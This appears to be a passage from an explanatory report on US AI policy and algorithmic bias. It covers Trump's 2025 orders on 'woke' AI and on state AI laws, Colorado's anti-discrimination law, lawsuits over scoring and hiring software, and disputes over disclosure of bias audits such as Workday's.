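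In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. His order against what he called "woke" AI cited a model that had changed the race of the Founding Fathers, as Gemini did. Senator Ed Markey objected that the order would pressure companies to avoid answers that might upset the administration. Requiring historical accuracy is reasonable, but neutrality is harder to define, and an official who dislikes a model's answers will be tempted to call them biased.

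In a third order, in December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. His main reason was that companies can't easily follow 50 different sets of rules. He also singled out Colorado's law, warning that it might force AI to give false results to avoid unequal effects. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Critics of the order pointed out that only Congress or the courts can override a state's law.

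The warning about false results has some basis. In the loan example, the lender could equalize approval rates only by treating people with the same savings differently. But when Optum and the researchers changed what Optum's hospital software predicted, the racial gap shrank because the scores matched patients' illnesses better. Colorado's original law also prohibited only unlawful unequal effects, so a lender with a good business reason for a gap could have defended it.

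### What has changed in practice

Lawsuits have done the most for people a system had already harmed. Houston's teachers won protection from scores they could not verify, and the tutoring company paid the applicants it had rejected. But lawsuits are slow, and they depend on somebody finding out about the software.

Some employers responded to New York's law by no longer using AI hiring tools, even though nobody was enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly those employers' recruiters chose without the tools, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure that.

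Audit rules may matter most for the evidence they produce. PYMNTS reports that Workday had to hand over the historical data used in its bias audits but could keep its internal testing secret. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their testing to keep the results confidential. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan argued that software is easier to investigate than a manager if the law makes companies hand over the evidence. But under the Workday ruling, a company can test its software, find that it discriminates and keep the results from the people the software rejected.
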